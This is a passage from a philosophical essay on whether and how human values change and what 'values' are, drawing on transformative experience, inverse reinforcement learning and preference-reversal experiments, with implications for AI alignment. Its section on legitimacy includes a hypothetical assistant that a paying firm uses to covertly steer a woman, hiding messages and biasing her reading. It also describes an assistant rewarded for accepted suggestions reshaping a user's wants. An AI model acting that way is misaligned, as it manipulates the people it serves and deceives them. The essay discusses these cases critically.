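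*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review, accepts that Callard describes a real phenomenon but objects that her aspirants respect their pursuits without wanting to engage in them. Most people who learn to love music enjoy some of it from the start, and that enjoyment may explain more of what they do than Callard allows. Her account also has a gap that matters for AI. A recruit to a violent movement may work just as hard to become someone she doesn't yet understand. Callard explains how a change can be a person's own doing, but if only the later self can judge whether the change was good, the recruit's change will count as good too.

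Other changes come from experiences that people cannot understand until they have them. In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they would never go back, but they cannot explain what it is like to someone who is still human. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence, because they now have vampires' preferences. Paul thinks that some of life's largest decisions are like this, and that the best way to make them is to ask whether you want to discover who you will become.

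The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. It transforms her epistemically if it teaches her what the experience is like and she could not have learned this any other way, as with a first taste of Vegemite. It transforms her personally if it changes her core preferences and aims. Paul's main example of both is parenthood, which the entry extends to adopted children. Critics mostly dispute the epistemic part. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has helped to bring up a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like, and Amy Kind argues that someone with a good enough imagination could work it out from babysitting. Paul replies that parenthood may not transform people who already know that much, because they have already been transformed. The dispute affects how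 rationally someone could choose to become a parent. Even if the critics are right and she could foresee that a child would change her priorities, they would still change.

An assistant could offer the woman statistics about how other adoptive parents felt. The encyclopedia describes a problem with using such statistics, raised by Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who might decline an epidural doesn't know that her own chance of calling childbirth miraculous is a half. The woman may likewise have some trait that makes her an exception, and she and the assistant may both be unaware of which trait matters.

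On Paul's account, something that comes after a choice changes the person. Ruth Chang argues in *Transformative Choices* that the choice itself can do this. Her theory concerns hard choices, in which, according to her *Human in the Loop!*, the options are "on a par", meaning that each is better in some respects, but neither is better overall and they are not equally good. Suppose the woman finds that the post abroad and her life at home are on a par. If they were equally good, adding a week of holiday to the post would make it the better option. It doesn't, and she would also think it absurd to toss a coin.

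In Chang's view, she can commit. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes commitment as putting oneself behind some feature of an option, which makes the option more valuable than it was. She could instead drift, choosing an option without standing behind it, as many people drift into relationships. If she commits to the quiet of her home town, she gives herself a new reason to stay, and her values change. A sceptic will say that she merely found out what she had cared about all along. This disagreement matters for what an AI assistant should do. If the sceptic is right, a very good predictor could in principle have found out what she cared about first and declined the post for her. But if she created the reason by committing, there was nothing to find beforehand, and the assistant should have recognised a hard choice and handed it back to her, as Chang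 proposes that machines do.

Whole societies also change their values, often when a new technology creates a situation on which nobody has a settled view. Ammann mentions contraception, which raised new questions about sex, marriage and the position of women once it became more reliable. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, explain such changes with ideas from the American pragmatist John Dewey. They treat values as tools for evaluating things, which people carry over from earlier experience and partly share with their society. Following Dewey, they distinguish an immediate response to something, the judgement people reach after inquiring into it, and the general value they take to the next case. These can change one another. Someone who feels uneasy on learning that a stranger's glasses contain a camera may ask what exactly is wrong, and come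 away with a broader idea of privacy.

If values are devices of this kind, people sometimes ought to change them, because a device made for old situations may work badly in new ones. But the same woman might instead get used to the cameras and stop minding them. Her value would then have adapted to the technology too, and we would need to look at how it changed to tell whether she had learned something or had merely been worn down.

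### What makes a change legitimate

If the adoption agency had secretly given the woman a drug that makes people grow attached to the next child they meet, she would be as devoted a mother as she is now. Most people would still think the agency had wronged her. Since she would end up with the same value either way, they must be objecting to the process that produced it.

Anna's lack of consent may partly explain what was wrong with the process, but consent cannot be the whole test. It can make even a drug acceptable, as when a depressed man takes medication so that he can care about his friends again. However, people cannot give fully informed consent to an experience they are unable to imagine, and if Paul is right, parenthood is one. Nor is consent always necessary, since a friend's chance remark about factory farming might change Anna's values without her permission. Consent is not always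 enough either, because people can agree to play a harmless-looking game and find a year later that it has crowded out everything else they cared about.

The difference may lie in whether the change responded to reasons. One can test this by asking what would have happened if the facts had been different. If the woman had found the weekends with her friend's children dull, or had seen that children were unhappy in her company, she would not have adopted. With the drug, she would have become attached regardless. The test explains why most people trust a change that came through argument or long acquaintance more than one that came through exhaustion or threats. It has to count experience as a source of reasons, or it would rule out falling in love. It also fits badly with Chang's commitments, which create a reason and so cannot be responses to it. And an adviser can exploit the test while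 telling only the truth. An assistant that told the woman every true thing in favour of the post abroad, and nothing against it, would change her mind by giving her reasons but would still have steered her.

That kind of steering is one form of manipulation, so we might ask for freedom from manipulation instead. But manipulation is hard to define. People who know exactly how an advertisement works may still buy the product, which counts against the common view that manipulation depends on concealment. Freedom from manipulation is also not enough to make a change legitimate. A head injury can make a gentle man callous without anyone manipulating him, and his family would be right not to treat his new indifference as simply what he now values.

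The last candidate is later endorsement, under which a change is legitimate if the person, looking back, approves of how it came about. Its advantage is that it leaves the verdict to her. But suppose the firm offering the post abroad pays the assistant's maker to change her mind. For a year the assistant holds back messages from the school about how happy the child is there. It responds warmly when she talks about her career and coolly when she talks about home. It also fills her reading with essays arguing that busy people do best when a well-informed machine quietly steers them. She takes the post. Then a journalist exposes the scheme. After reading every detail, the woman says she is grateful, because without it she would have settled for a smaller life.

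Her approval is sincere and fully informed, and it may last until she dies. But it does nothing to excuse the scheme, because the scheme gave her the standard by which she approves of it. Anyone able to change a person's values this thoroughly can usually secure her approval as well, so the most thorough manipulators would pass a test of later endorsement most easily. Requiring her earlier self's approval too would block the scheme, but it would also have blocked the adoption, which she would have rejected at twenty-five. Regret is no better as a sign that a change in values was wrong. A man who gave up a profitable ivory trade because of good arguments may wish, when he is old and poor, that he had never heard them.

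Some writers on AI alignment look instead at self-determination, meaning how far the person steers the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. Self-determination comes in degrees, which suits the many cases in between. If a video site had shown the woman hundreds of films about adoption, nobody would have lied to her and she could have closed the page, but the site would have chosen the films because they kept her watching, whether or not adoption was a good idea for her. Self-determination cannot be the whole answer either, because some good changes cannot be reversed, and a parent who wanted to stop after a month would not be free to.

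No single test sorts all of these cases, but consent and later approval count most when the person could find out what was influencing her, had access to the opposing considerations, and would have reached a different view if those considerations had been stronger. Consent and approval count for little when someone has arranged for her not to notice the influence. Even without a theory of legitimacy, an assistant can check some of this in its own conduct, such as whether it has told her who paid for a recommendation and shown her the best case against it.

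### Causing bad changes and blocking good ones

An AI system can change people's values illegitimately without anyone intending it. Suppose engineers reward an assistant for suggestions that its user accepts. It can raise its score by learning what she wants, or by making her want things that are easier to supply. If it recommends the same few restaurants until she stops thinking of others, its score may rise as if it had learned her taste. The effect depends on the system's design. A system that only tries to get the next click may instead make people more erratic, because what tempts someone now can be a poor guide to what she will want tomorrow. Experiments are needed to measure how strong such influence is in practice.

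The same problem arises before anyone starts using a technology. The Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), an interview with Paul, discusses whether people deciding how to engage with social media should go by their current preferences or the ones they will have as users. A company that reports how satisfied its users are assumes, without arguing for it, that the later preferences should count, as do friends who have become vampires and recommend it.

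The opposite danger is that AI locks in today's values. A capable assistant that followed the instruction the woman gave at twenty-five would have declined invitations from friends with children and filtered out articles about adoption. She would never have had the suspicion that led to her aspiration. At forty-five she would be free, successful and content, and her choices would match her stated values almost perfectly. Nothing in her behaviour or survey answers would show that anything had gone wrong.

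Writing values down can have a similar effect even if nobody intends it. A school that measures success by grades will pay less attention to curiosity, and after a few years its teachers may struggle to recognise it. Recruiters who read job applications themselves sometimes find a candidate who changes their idea of what the job needs. An AI system that ranks the same applications by the firm's existing criteria will be more consistent, but the firm will lose the chance to learn that its criteria were poor.

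This can wrong the woman even though she asked for it. People do bind their future selves legitimately, as when a recovering gambler bars himself from every casino in town. But he knows from experience what he is giving up, and the ban covers only one activity, whereas the woman was shutting out most of family life and knew little about it. There is also a general reason to let values change, which goes back to John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty. People have often been wrong about what is worth wanting, and they cannot correct the mistake if they cannot change their minds. If engineers in 1800 had built machines to uphold the values of gentlemen, those machines might still be supporting duelling today.

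An assistant cannot escape both dangers by staying neutral, because what it puts at the top of her reading and what it leaves out will both influence her. Kanwal and Tran accept this and recast alignment as controlling how preferences develop over time instead of satisfying fixed ones. That is more realistic, but designers must then decide which developments are good, and they will need a standard of legitimacy to do it.

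### Whether the standard can change too

A standard of legitimacy is itself a value, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to be steadier than other values. For centuries many parents arranged their children's marriages and saw nothing improper in it, but in many places people now expect the couple to decide. The woman may have resented her family trying to influence her when she was twenty-five, and at forty-five she may think that people who love each other owe each other frank advice. If designers build in the standard of their own day, they fix a present value in place, which this view warns against. If they let the standard change, a system that could shift people's idea of manipulation could make its influence on them count as acceptable, and so avoid breaking the rule against manipulating them.

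Defenders can reply that the standard requires much less agreement than a full list of values would. People who disagree about God, children and money can still agree that nobody should change their minds by hiding letters. This narrows the problem but doesn't remove it. A devout parent may see strict religious schooling as the proper way to pass on a faith, while a secular neighbour sees it as indoctrination.

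A better reply is to judge changes in the standard of legitimate influence by that same standard. Many constitutions include rules for amending them, and a country that follows those rules can end up with a very different constitution without a coup. Similarly, people may revise their idea of legitimate influence as long as the revision comes about in a way their present idea allows. The woman's change of mind about family advice would be legitimate if it came from years of giving and receiving such advice. In the scheme with the job offer, the assistant changed her view of being steered by secretly steering her, which was illegitimate by the standard she held when the scheme began. However, this reply takes the starting standard for granted. A society that already sees nothing wrong with indoctrination could use its own standard to approve more of it, and a long series of acceptable steps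 could still lead to a terrible result.

Science offers some reassurance about starting from standards that may later change. Researchers have changed their standards of evidence many times, and now often insist on control groups they once did without, yet people still distinguish legitimate research from misconduct. People can improve a standard while using it by noticing where it gives results they cannot accept on reflection. Van de Poel and Kudina would expect this if values are tools that people adjust in use. But people may not be able to correct moral standards by experiment, as they can scientific ones.

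The objection may also undermine itself. Someone who complains that designers would be imposing their standard on later generations presumably thinks that people should be free to form their own values, and that is itself a standard of legitimacy. This reply doesn't work against someone who thinks that no way of changing people's values is worse than any other, but that person couldn't object to the agency with the drug, as most people do. In practice, designers have to decide who can revise the standard. If the AI system can revise it, or can quietly shape the opinions of those who do, the rule no longer restrains the system. That is a reason to let only people revise the standard, and to be strictest about AI influence on their views of AI influence.

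## The view that "human values" are a description and not a thing in the mind

A sceptic can doubt that the woman has values at all, although people who think her values lasted and people who think they changed agree that she does. She adopted a child, turned down work and says the child matters most. On the sceptical view, "her values" is a summary that she and others make of these observable facts, and nothing in her mind corresponds to it. Two AI systems could then summarise her differently without either being mistaken.

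Alexey Turchin has made this case at length for AI safety. *Literature Review*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, compares what 22 AI safety researchers had written about the nature of human values by early 2019, and finds that their theories contradict one another. In some theories values are hidden in the brain, and in others they appear only in behaviour. Some reduce values to two drives, survival and reproduction, while others need a huge table linking every concept a person has to a reward. This disagreement is weak evidence that there is nothing to find, since physicists once disagreed about heat, which is real. Turchin's main arguments are about what a value would have to be.

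### Turchin's case

Turchin distinguishes two readings of the claim that people have values. It may mean that each brain contains one stable source of a person's choices, feelings and statements, which a good enough instrument could measure. Or it may mean that people act under the influence of their situation, habits, moods, unconscious desires and chance, and that observers use "values" as shorthand to describe this. Turchin favours the second reading. A goal that an engineer writes into a program exists regardless of who observes it, but a description depends on the observer. Turchin compares values to a mountain with several summits, which people can count as one mountain, two or three, depending on how detailed a model they want.

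Turchin thinks some descriptions of human values are inadequate. People's statements about their preferences are definite facts when they make them, but it is doubtful that a deeper level of "true values" produces those statements. The doubt matters most when a system extrapolates, because a summary can fit the cases it summarises and fail elsewhere. In Turchin's example, a model that predicts four in five of people's choices is good enough to sell T-shirts, but not to decide whether humanity should upload its minds into computers.

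Value learning also assumes that a person's thoughts, statements, behaviour and emotions all point to the same values, which Turchin gives reasons to doubt. Someone who wants cake and wants just as badly to lose weight may do nothing, so an observer learns of neither desire. A man who says he likes poetry could mean that he writes it for an hour a day or that he reads his girlfriend's poems once a week. Many experiments have also found that people choose differently when they are drunk, tired or under social pressure, and a record of their choices does not show which ones to count as evidence of their values.

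Turchin also argues that no one can separate values from the mind that has them. People don't have values the way they have music files, which they can delete or give to a friend. Spelling out "I like poetry" in enough detail to act on requires adding memories, habits and beliefs, with no obvious place to stop before describing the whole brain. A value taken out of a person may also lose what kept it in check. Someone who loves food stops eating when full, but a fox in a henhouse kills every chicken because foxes evolved without any mechanism to stop them. A machine that maximised one human desire could behave like the fox.

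Turchin concludes that AI safety researchers should replace the idea of human values or use it very cautiously, and should give more attention to methods that don't rely on it, such as confining AI systems, limiting their capabilities or modelling whole brains. Turchin also thinks that wants are easier to learn than values. An owner can tell from a cat's meow that the cat wants the door opened, but would have to assume a great deal to say what the cat values.

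These arguments vary in strength. If two thermometers in a room give different readings, at least one is faulty, but the room still has a temperature. Similarly, the woman's statements and behaviour could conflict because one of them is a poor guide to her values. Turchin needs a reason to think that no amount of evidence would settle what her values are, and the best candidate is a mathematical result.

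### One choice, several possible values

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even a complete record of an expert's behaviour leaves the reward partly undetermined. Suppose one reward function adds a bonus when a traveller arrives in a city and later subtracts it with interest. The two cancel out wherever she goes, so they don't affect what she should do, and an observer can't tell from her choices whether they exist. This ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly how she turns rewards into choices, which the observer usually has to guess. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how far people can depart from the standard assumptions about how they choose before the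 inferred reward goes wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without assuming anything about how rational the person is. They describe the person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which represents all the person's skill, bias and confusion in pursuing the reward. The planner turns the reward into a policy, π, which gives an action for every situation. A planner and a reward fit the person if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer cannot help.

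Suppose the woman can stay at home or take the post abroad, and she stays. At least four pairs of planner and reward fit her choice:

| How she chooses | Reward for home | Reward for abroad | What would serve her best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Staying |
| Picks the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Going |
| Stays whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
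| Stays unless going is better by 2 or more | 0 | 1 | Going |

The first three rows follow Armstrong and Mindermann's general construction. In the second, she likes home less but always picks what she likes less, so the two reversals cancel out. A friend might give the fourth description, saying that she would be happier abroad but clings to what she knows. All four predict the same choice but imply different things about what an assistant should do for her.

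The assistant cannot make itself safe by hedging. Suppose that one of two options is worth 1 and the other −1, but the assistant doesn't know which. The wrong choice loses 2 compared with the right one. If the assistant tosses a coin, its expected loss is 1, half the worst possible, and no other method guarantees a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a theorem that extends this to more complicated settings. For any policy, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible.

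Scientists' usual preference for simple hypotheses does little to rule out the silly pairs in the second and third rows. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Running any pair that fits the woman produces her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But the silly pairs are just the policy with a line or two of code added, such as "ignore the reward and do this", so they are about as simple as a pair can be. Turning a sensible pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so simplicity barely distinguishes a woman who loves her home from one who hates it and always chooses what she hates.

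Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how large this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

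Critics have answered that the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and someone could always propose the "law" that everything happens exactly as it did, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The sensible account of the woman, though complicated, might also be the simplest one, since a brain that pursues things imperfectly did produce her behaviour. This is a good objection to the conjecture. It is weaker against the two minus signs, because the sensible account would be only slightly simpler than its opposite, and an assistant that got the sign wrong would work against everything she wants.

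The result is about what can be inferred from behaviour, though, and it applies to any agent, including a chess program. From the moves alone, one could describe the program as trying to lose but choosing its moves badly. A programmer who reads the code can see that it searches for winning moves. The woman could also have definite values that can't be inferred from her choices. Turchin's conclusion requires the further claim that looking inside her brain would not settle the question either, because someone would still have to decide which processes count as wanting and which as error.

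Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, arguing that a person's preferences are an interpretation we choose, not a fact about the world. On his view, the interpretation feels like a fact because people share an inherited capacity for empathy and so tend to interpret one another in the same way. A commenter called Veedrac objected that people really do like some things more than others, just as some things are hotter than others whether we number temperatures upwards or downwards. Armstrong replied that an outside observer without human empathy would not attribute any particular preferences to people, and that it would be enough to give an AI system our way of interpreting people. Veedrac seems right about pain, which is bad for the sufferer whether or not anyone interprets it. Armstrong's view is more plausible in the case of the post abroad, where the woman has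 many conflicting feelings and somebody has to decide which ones count.

### Preferences made by the question

Experiments strongly support Turchin's claim that different ways of asking can give different answers. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average payoff of $3.94.

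In the first experiment, 173 students said whether they would rather play the safe bet or the long shot in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If both answers came from the same underlying values, the students should have put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. But 127 of them (73%) set a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Careless answers would have produced errors in both directions, yet 83% of the students never made the opposite reversal. Students also reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

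Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet differently from how they choose between bets. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and reduce it to allow for the odds, but not by enough. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, and the chance of winning influences them more. In a second experiment, students named the most they would pay for a bet. Reversals became less common, but 46 of the 66 students still made the predicted kind at a higher rate than the opposite kind. In a third, 14 men received careful instructions, made every decision three times and played for real money. Six reversed every time they chose the safe bet, and five did so sometimes.

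In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) then repeated the test in a Las Vegas casino, where a professional dealer ran the game and 44 people completed it with their own money. When players chose the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 81% of the time. The casino also offered mirror-image bets that lost money on average. When players chose the one with the large possible loss, they priced the other higher 76% of the time, as the theory predicts if people start from the amount they could lose. This counts against the idea that players asked high prices simply because they liked to gamble.

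The transcript of Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview with one student shows how firmly someone can hold both a preference and prices that contradict it. He preferred a safe bet that he priced at 400 points to a long shot that he priced at 550. Lichtenstein explained that she could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he liked better, and then buy the safe bet back for 401. He would be 149 points poorer, and she could repeat the trades. He saw the problem at once and laughed, but he still would not say that he would be happier playing the long shot.

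An assistant that learned from this student's choices would therefore infer different preferences from one that learned from his prices, even if both had perfect records. But he had never seen the bets before and had little reason to have a settled view of them. Both answers could also come from two lasting concerns, to win a lot and to be fairly sure of winning, which affect his choices and prices to different degrees. In their casino report, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that mental shortcuts can "do an injustice" to a person's "underlying system of values", so they did not take reversals to show that there was no such system. The experiments are good evidence that people construct many preferences when asked for them, but much weaker evidence that the woman's attachment to her child depends on the wording of the question.

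### Doubts from sociology

Some sociologists distrust the noun "values". Ann Swidler argued in 1986 that culture shapes conduct more by giving people habits and skills than by giving them ends to pursue, so people who profess the same values may live very differently. Martin and Lembo (2020), in *On the Other Side of Values*, propose replacing the concept. They note that Western philosophers wrote about action for some 2,200 years without this abstract plural. Saying that an apple has value for the person who picks it does not imply that, besides the picker and the apple, there are values that explain the picking.

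Martin and Lembo argue that researchers define values as what people think they should do, but support their theories with data on what people would do. Gunnar Myrdal, who studied race in America in the 1940s, met Southern landowners who sincerely prized honesty and bragged about cheating Black people. If values are what people think they should do, the landowners valued honesty, but anyone who relied on that to predict their conduct would have been misled. Limiting the value to honesty within their own group may not solve the problem, because they might have made exceptions there too, and listing the cases in which someone is honest does not explain why they are honest in those cases. If values are instead whatever leads people to act as they do, then everything that moves in a regular way has them, including a leech that heads for skin and a rock that rolls downhill.

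Martin and Lembo would speak of interests instead of values. A person has an interest in a particular thing when she cares about it and invests part of herself in it. The woman's interest in her child explains why she stays at home, without appeal to a separate value of benevolence. Knowing her interests would help an assistant with things she already cares about. It would help less with new things, because the assistant can't infer from her interest in this child whether she would want to foster another.

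Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Ah Motiva 2*, keeps the word "values" but denies that a human value is a single part of the mind. A friendship, for example, includes habits of attention, such as noticing the friend in the street sooner than one would notice an acquaintance. It also includes memories, and skills that people use best in the friend's company. These support one another, so a chance sighting can revive a friendship that was fading. If someone lost all of them and kept only a feeling of warmth, the feeling might soon fade too. Even liking blueberries involves the eyes and hands, because people have to know what blueberries are to value them, and they learn this by looking and picking.

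If Benson-Tilsen is right, Turchin is right that nobody could extract a value from a brain like a file, but the value can still exist. The woman's command of English also involves her hearing, her memory and the muscles of her mouth, and nobody doubts that she speaks English. Benson-Tilsen adds that a person could write down that someone is a good friend and later act on the note, so people can record part of a value outside the mind.

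### Descriptions that pick out something real

Turchin writes that values could exist only if someone could find the region of the brain that holds them as explicit rules. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, had already argued for a position between this and the view that talk of the mind is fiction. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A ring's centre of gravity lies in the empty space in its middle, but engineers who use it in their calculations get the right answers.

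For Dennett, a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example uses pictures of 900 dots, in rows that alternate ten black dots with ten white ones. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending "ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white" takes far fewer. If a few dots are wrong, one can add a list of exceptions and still save space. As the errors increase, the list grows until the short description saves nothing.

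"She puts her child first" could pass this test because, with a list of exceptions, it summarizes thousands of decisions about schools, working hours and holidays. It is not empty in the way Martin and Lembo fear, because she could have behaved in ways that it would not help to summarize. By contrast, saying that a rock wants to reach the valley adds nothing to what gravity already predicts. The test also suggests a reply to Turchin's mountain. The number of summits depends on how deep a dip must be to separate two of them, but once people agree on a depth, there is a correct count.

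So a description can depend on an observer's purposes and still be true. But Dennett's test concerns prediction, and the four accounts of the woman's decision to stay at home all predict it. The pattern in her choices may be real without showing which part of it an assistant should serve. Dennett mentions copy-editors, who improve a text by removing its errors. An assistant that tries to pursue her values better than she does has a similar task, but a copy-editor can usually tell what a misspelt word should be. If she turns down the post, the assistant has to judge whether that was an error or what she meant.

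Many other cases don't present this difficulty. Critics of Turchin point out that almost everyone almost always wants to avoid sudden injury, the death of people they love, and accusations that would turn all their friends against them. What people say, do and feel agree in these cases, and changing the question makes little difference. One could still describe a man who avoids fires as wanting to be burned and always failing, but designers can rule out that description by assuming that people generally avoid what hurts them, which hardly anyone would dispute. Language models also learn much of how humans explain behaviour from their training text. Turchin replied that it would be hard to make a complete and safe list of such preferences. His objection is a reason not to rely on the list alone, but it isn't a reason to doubt the preferences on it.

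### Building values from partial preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". They hope that a few "normative assumptions" about what people want and how they go wrong would let a system infer the rest from data. They think people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Armstrong has suggested treating regret as a sign of what a person really wanted. Turchin and Denkenberger object that someone might have a disorder that made them regret every choice. This shows that the rule needs exceptions, as most useful rules do. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* looks for a starting point in what evolution led people to want. That would also need exceptions, since adopting an unrelated child does nothing to spread the adoptive parent's genes.

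Armstrong's plan, as Turchin and Denkenberger summarise it, is to identify a person's preferences, combine them into a utility function that scores outcomes, and check that the result is not terribly wrong. The plan starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes within a mental model of some limited situation. The woman might prefer a garden to a balcony when she imagines her child playing, and a short journey to a long one when she imagines her mornings. The system would build the function from these preferences, so it need not have been in her head beforehand, and it would only have to be good enough.

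Turchin admired the plan but was not convinced. It assumes a particular model of the mind, and a different model, such as Freud's, might produce a different function from the same person. Each function could be consistent, so consistency would not show which was good. Turchin also doubted that the partial preferences exist before anyone asks about them. People asked to choose between tea and coffee may picture a large coffee and a small tea and choose on that basis, but different wording might have led them to picture something else. The plan would then have to find mental models instead of values, and these are no easier to find in the brain. Reading such models directly from brains might also require very powerful technology, which the AI system would have before learning what people would not want done with it.

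Armstrong answered that two models of the mind could produce different functions without either being dramatically wrong. He added that people's tastes, and their wishes about how to make such choices, can settle the question about tea. That is surely enough there, but in the case of the post abroad, small differences in how the system weighs the woman's career against her child could decide the outcome. The function would then reflect the judgement of the system's builders as well as her own.

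Turchin would rather have an AI system follow orders together with agreed, written norms such as laws. Turchin's example is an order to bring tea without killing the cat or filling the universe with teapots. No law mentions teapots, and the order leaves out everything else the person would mind losing, such as the dog or the neighbours' sleep. To carry out the order safely, a machine would have to know most of what that person cares about, even if nobody called that knowledge a theory of values.

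## The view that there are several concepts of values and none is the real one

A machine that knew everything its owner would mind losing might or might not know the owner's values, depending on what "values" means. Turchin doubts that anything in the mind corresponds to the word, but a pluralist about the concept of values thinks several things do. On this view, the word expresses several sound concepts, none of them is the real one, and people switch between them without noticing.

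The view that there are several concepts of values is independent of the value pluralism that Queloz draws on, which says that many different things are valuable. Someone who thinks happiness is the only good can still notice that "her values" sometimes means what a woman thinks is good and sometimes what motivates her. Pluralism about the concept also doesn't imply relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on the standards of a person or society. Such a pluralist can believe that torture is wrong everywhere and still think that a psychologist who describes a torturer's values is describing something other than what is right.

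### Four concepts from the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether scientists should keep their values out of their reasoning. Elliott and Korf argue in *Values in Science* that the participants have often meant different things by "values", and they distinguish four concepts.

Values can be standards for choice. Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as standards scientists use to choose between theories. He called them values and not rules because scientists who share them can still weigh them differently. This concept explains how people can choose for reasons without following a formula, but it doesn't cover everything the debate counts as a value. A toxicologist who demands more evidence before calling a chemical safe, because a mistake could poison people, is thinking about consequences and not about what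 makes a theory good.

Values can also be causal factors, in the sense of anything that influences what scientists do. If a scientist pursues a theory because it predicts well and because it will help her keep her job, both reasons count as values. This breadth is useful to anyone looking for influences that scientists don't notice in themselves, but it puts a bias in the same category as a principle.

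Many social scientists treat values as beliefs or attitudes about what is desirable. Schwartz's questionnaires fit this concept, since respondents report what is important to them. This narrower concept leaves out most biases, but such beliefs can be hard to identify, even for the person who has them. It is also hard to apply to institutions. A funding rule, for example, has no beliefs but may favour some people's health over others'.

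Finally, values can be the desirable things themselves, such as freedom or public health. This concept lets us say that a funding rule harms something of value without knowing what anyone thinks. But not everyone would call such things values, and Elliott and Korf doubt that an adequate account of values in science could leave out scientists' beliefs about them.

Elliott had defined values in an earlier book as things "desirable or worthy of pursuit", but the joint paper doesn't defend that definition against the others. Elliott and Korf decline to pick one because the concepts suit different work. For example, if a member of a panel that assesses the risks of a chemical owns shares in the manufacturer, the money is a causal factor, and the sensible response may be to remove the member. When the panel decides how much evidence to demand, it needs beliefs about which mistakes would be worst,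 and the sensible response is to debate them openly. If regulators have to act soon, speed becomes a standard for choosing a test method. Someone who says that values have no place in science may therefore be right about the shares but wrong about the beliefs and the standard.

### An honest man who lies

Elliott and Korf confine their claim to debates about science, so we need to check whether the four concepts also lead to different conclusions about everyday life. Suppose a building surveyor has always prided himself on honest reports. His firm runs short of money, and his employer threatens to fire him if he keeps scaring off buyers. For the past year, he has failed to mention serious cracks in nine out of ten reports. He is ashamed of this and still reprimands trainees who do the same. He also cares more about his colleagues' jobs than he used to. Have his values changed?

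| Concept | What to look at | Have his values changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for choice | How he judges reports, including his own | No. He still condemns a report that leaves out cracks. |
| Causal factors | What makes him write what he writes | Yes. Fear of dismissal now decides it. |
| Beliefs or attitudes about the desirable | What he thinks is important | Partly. Honesty matters to him as much as ever, but his colleagues' jobs matter more. |
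| Desirable things | What is worth pursuing | No. Honesty is as worthwhile as it was, though his reports contain less of it. |

Some of these answers depend on further choices. If we say that he always feared dismissal and that only the threat is new, then the causes within him have stayed the same. Researchers who use Schwartz's questionnaires usually compare each value with the person's other values, so they might report that honesty had become less important to him simply because his colleagues' jobs had become more important.

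The choice of concept affects what an AI assistant would write for him. An assistant that drafts his reports will leave out the cracks if it learns from what he wrote last year, but include them if it learns from what he tells his trainees. He could sincerely say that either draft reflects his values.

### What alignment researchers have meant

A common argument about AI risk holds that people broadly share something called human values, that it would be catastrophic if AI systems lacked them, and that they are a very narrow target, which people must make an exceptional effort to hit. A critic on an online forum replied that "human values" has at least three meanings, and that a different step of the argument fails under each. If the term means the objectives that individuals pursue, such as wealth and status for themselves and their families, people don't share them, since two people who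 each want to be rich want different things. If it means the rules that let people live together, such as the ban on murder, the target may not be narrow, because many civilisations could arrive at such rules. If it means the tastes and customs of particular cultures, losing them might be sad but not catastrophic.

The critic is right that the argument must keep to one meaning of "values" throughout. But someone could repair it by using the word only for the rules for living together and specifying those rules more precisely. As another contributor pointed out, people don't apply their rules against murder to animals, so an AI system might have similar rules and not apply them to people. The critic correctly answered that whether a system will follow a rule is separate from how narrow a target the rule is, but a rule against murder that protects humans is a narrower target than one that doesn't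 specify whom it protects.

Turchin and Denkenberger sort the conflicting theories in their survey along two axes, by how complex a person's values are supposed to be and by whether they lie in the brain or in behaviour. They also separate theories that would apply to any mind from those that depend on human psychology. They conclude that the field needs a theory about theories of values. A pluralist would add that theories at opposite ends of an axis need not conflict, because they may describe different things.

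One proposal in the survey comes close to this view. Sabrina Kavanagh, Erin Linebarger and Nandi Schoots distinguish liking, wanting and approving, which can occur in any of eight combinations. They suggest inferring what people like from their facial expressions, what they want from their choices, and what they approve of from their statements. The surveyor wants to file the false report, in the sense that he chooses to, but he neither likes nor approves of doing so.

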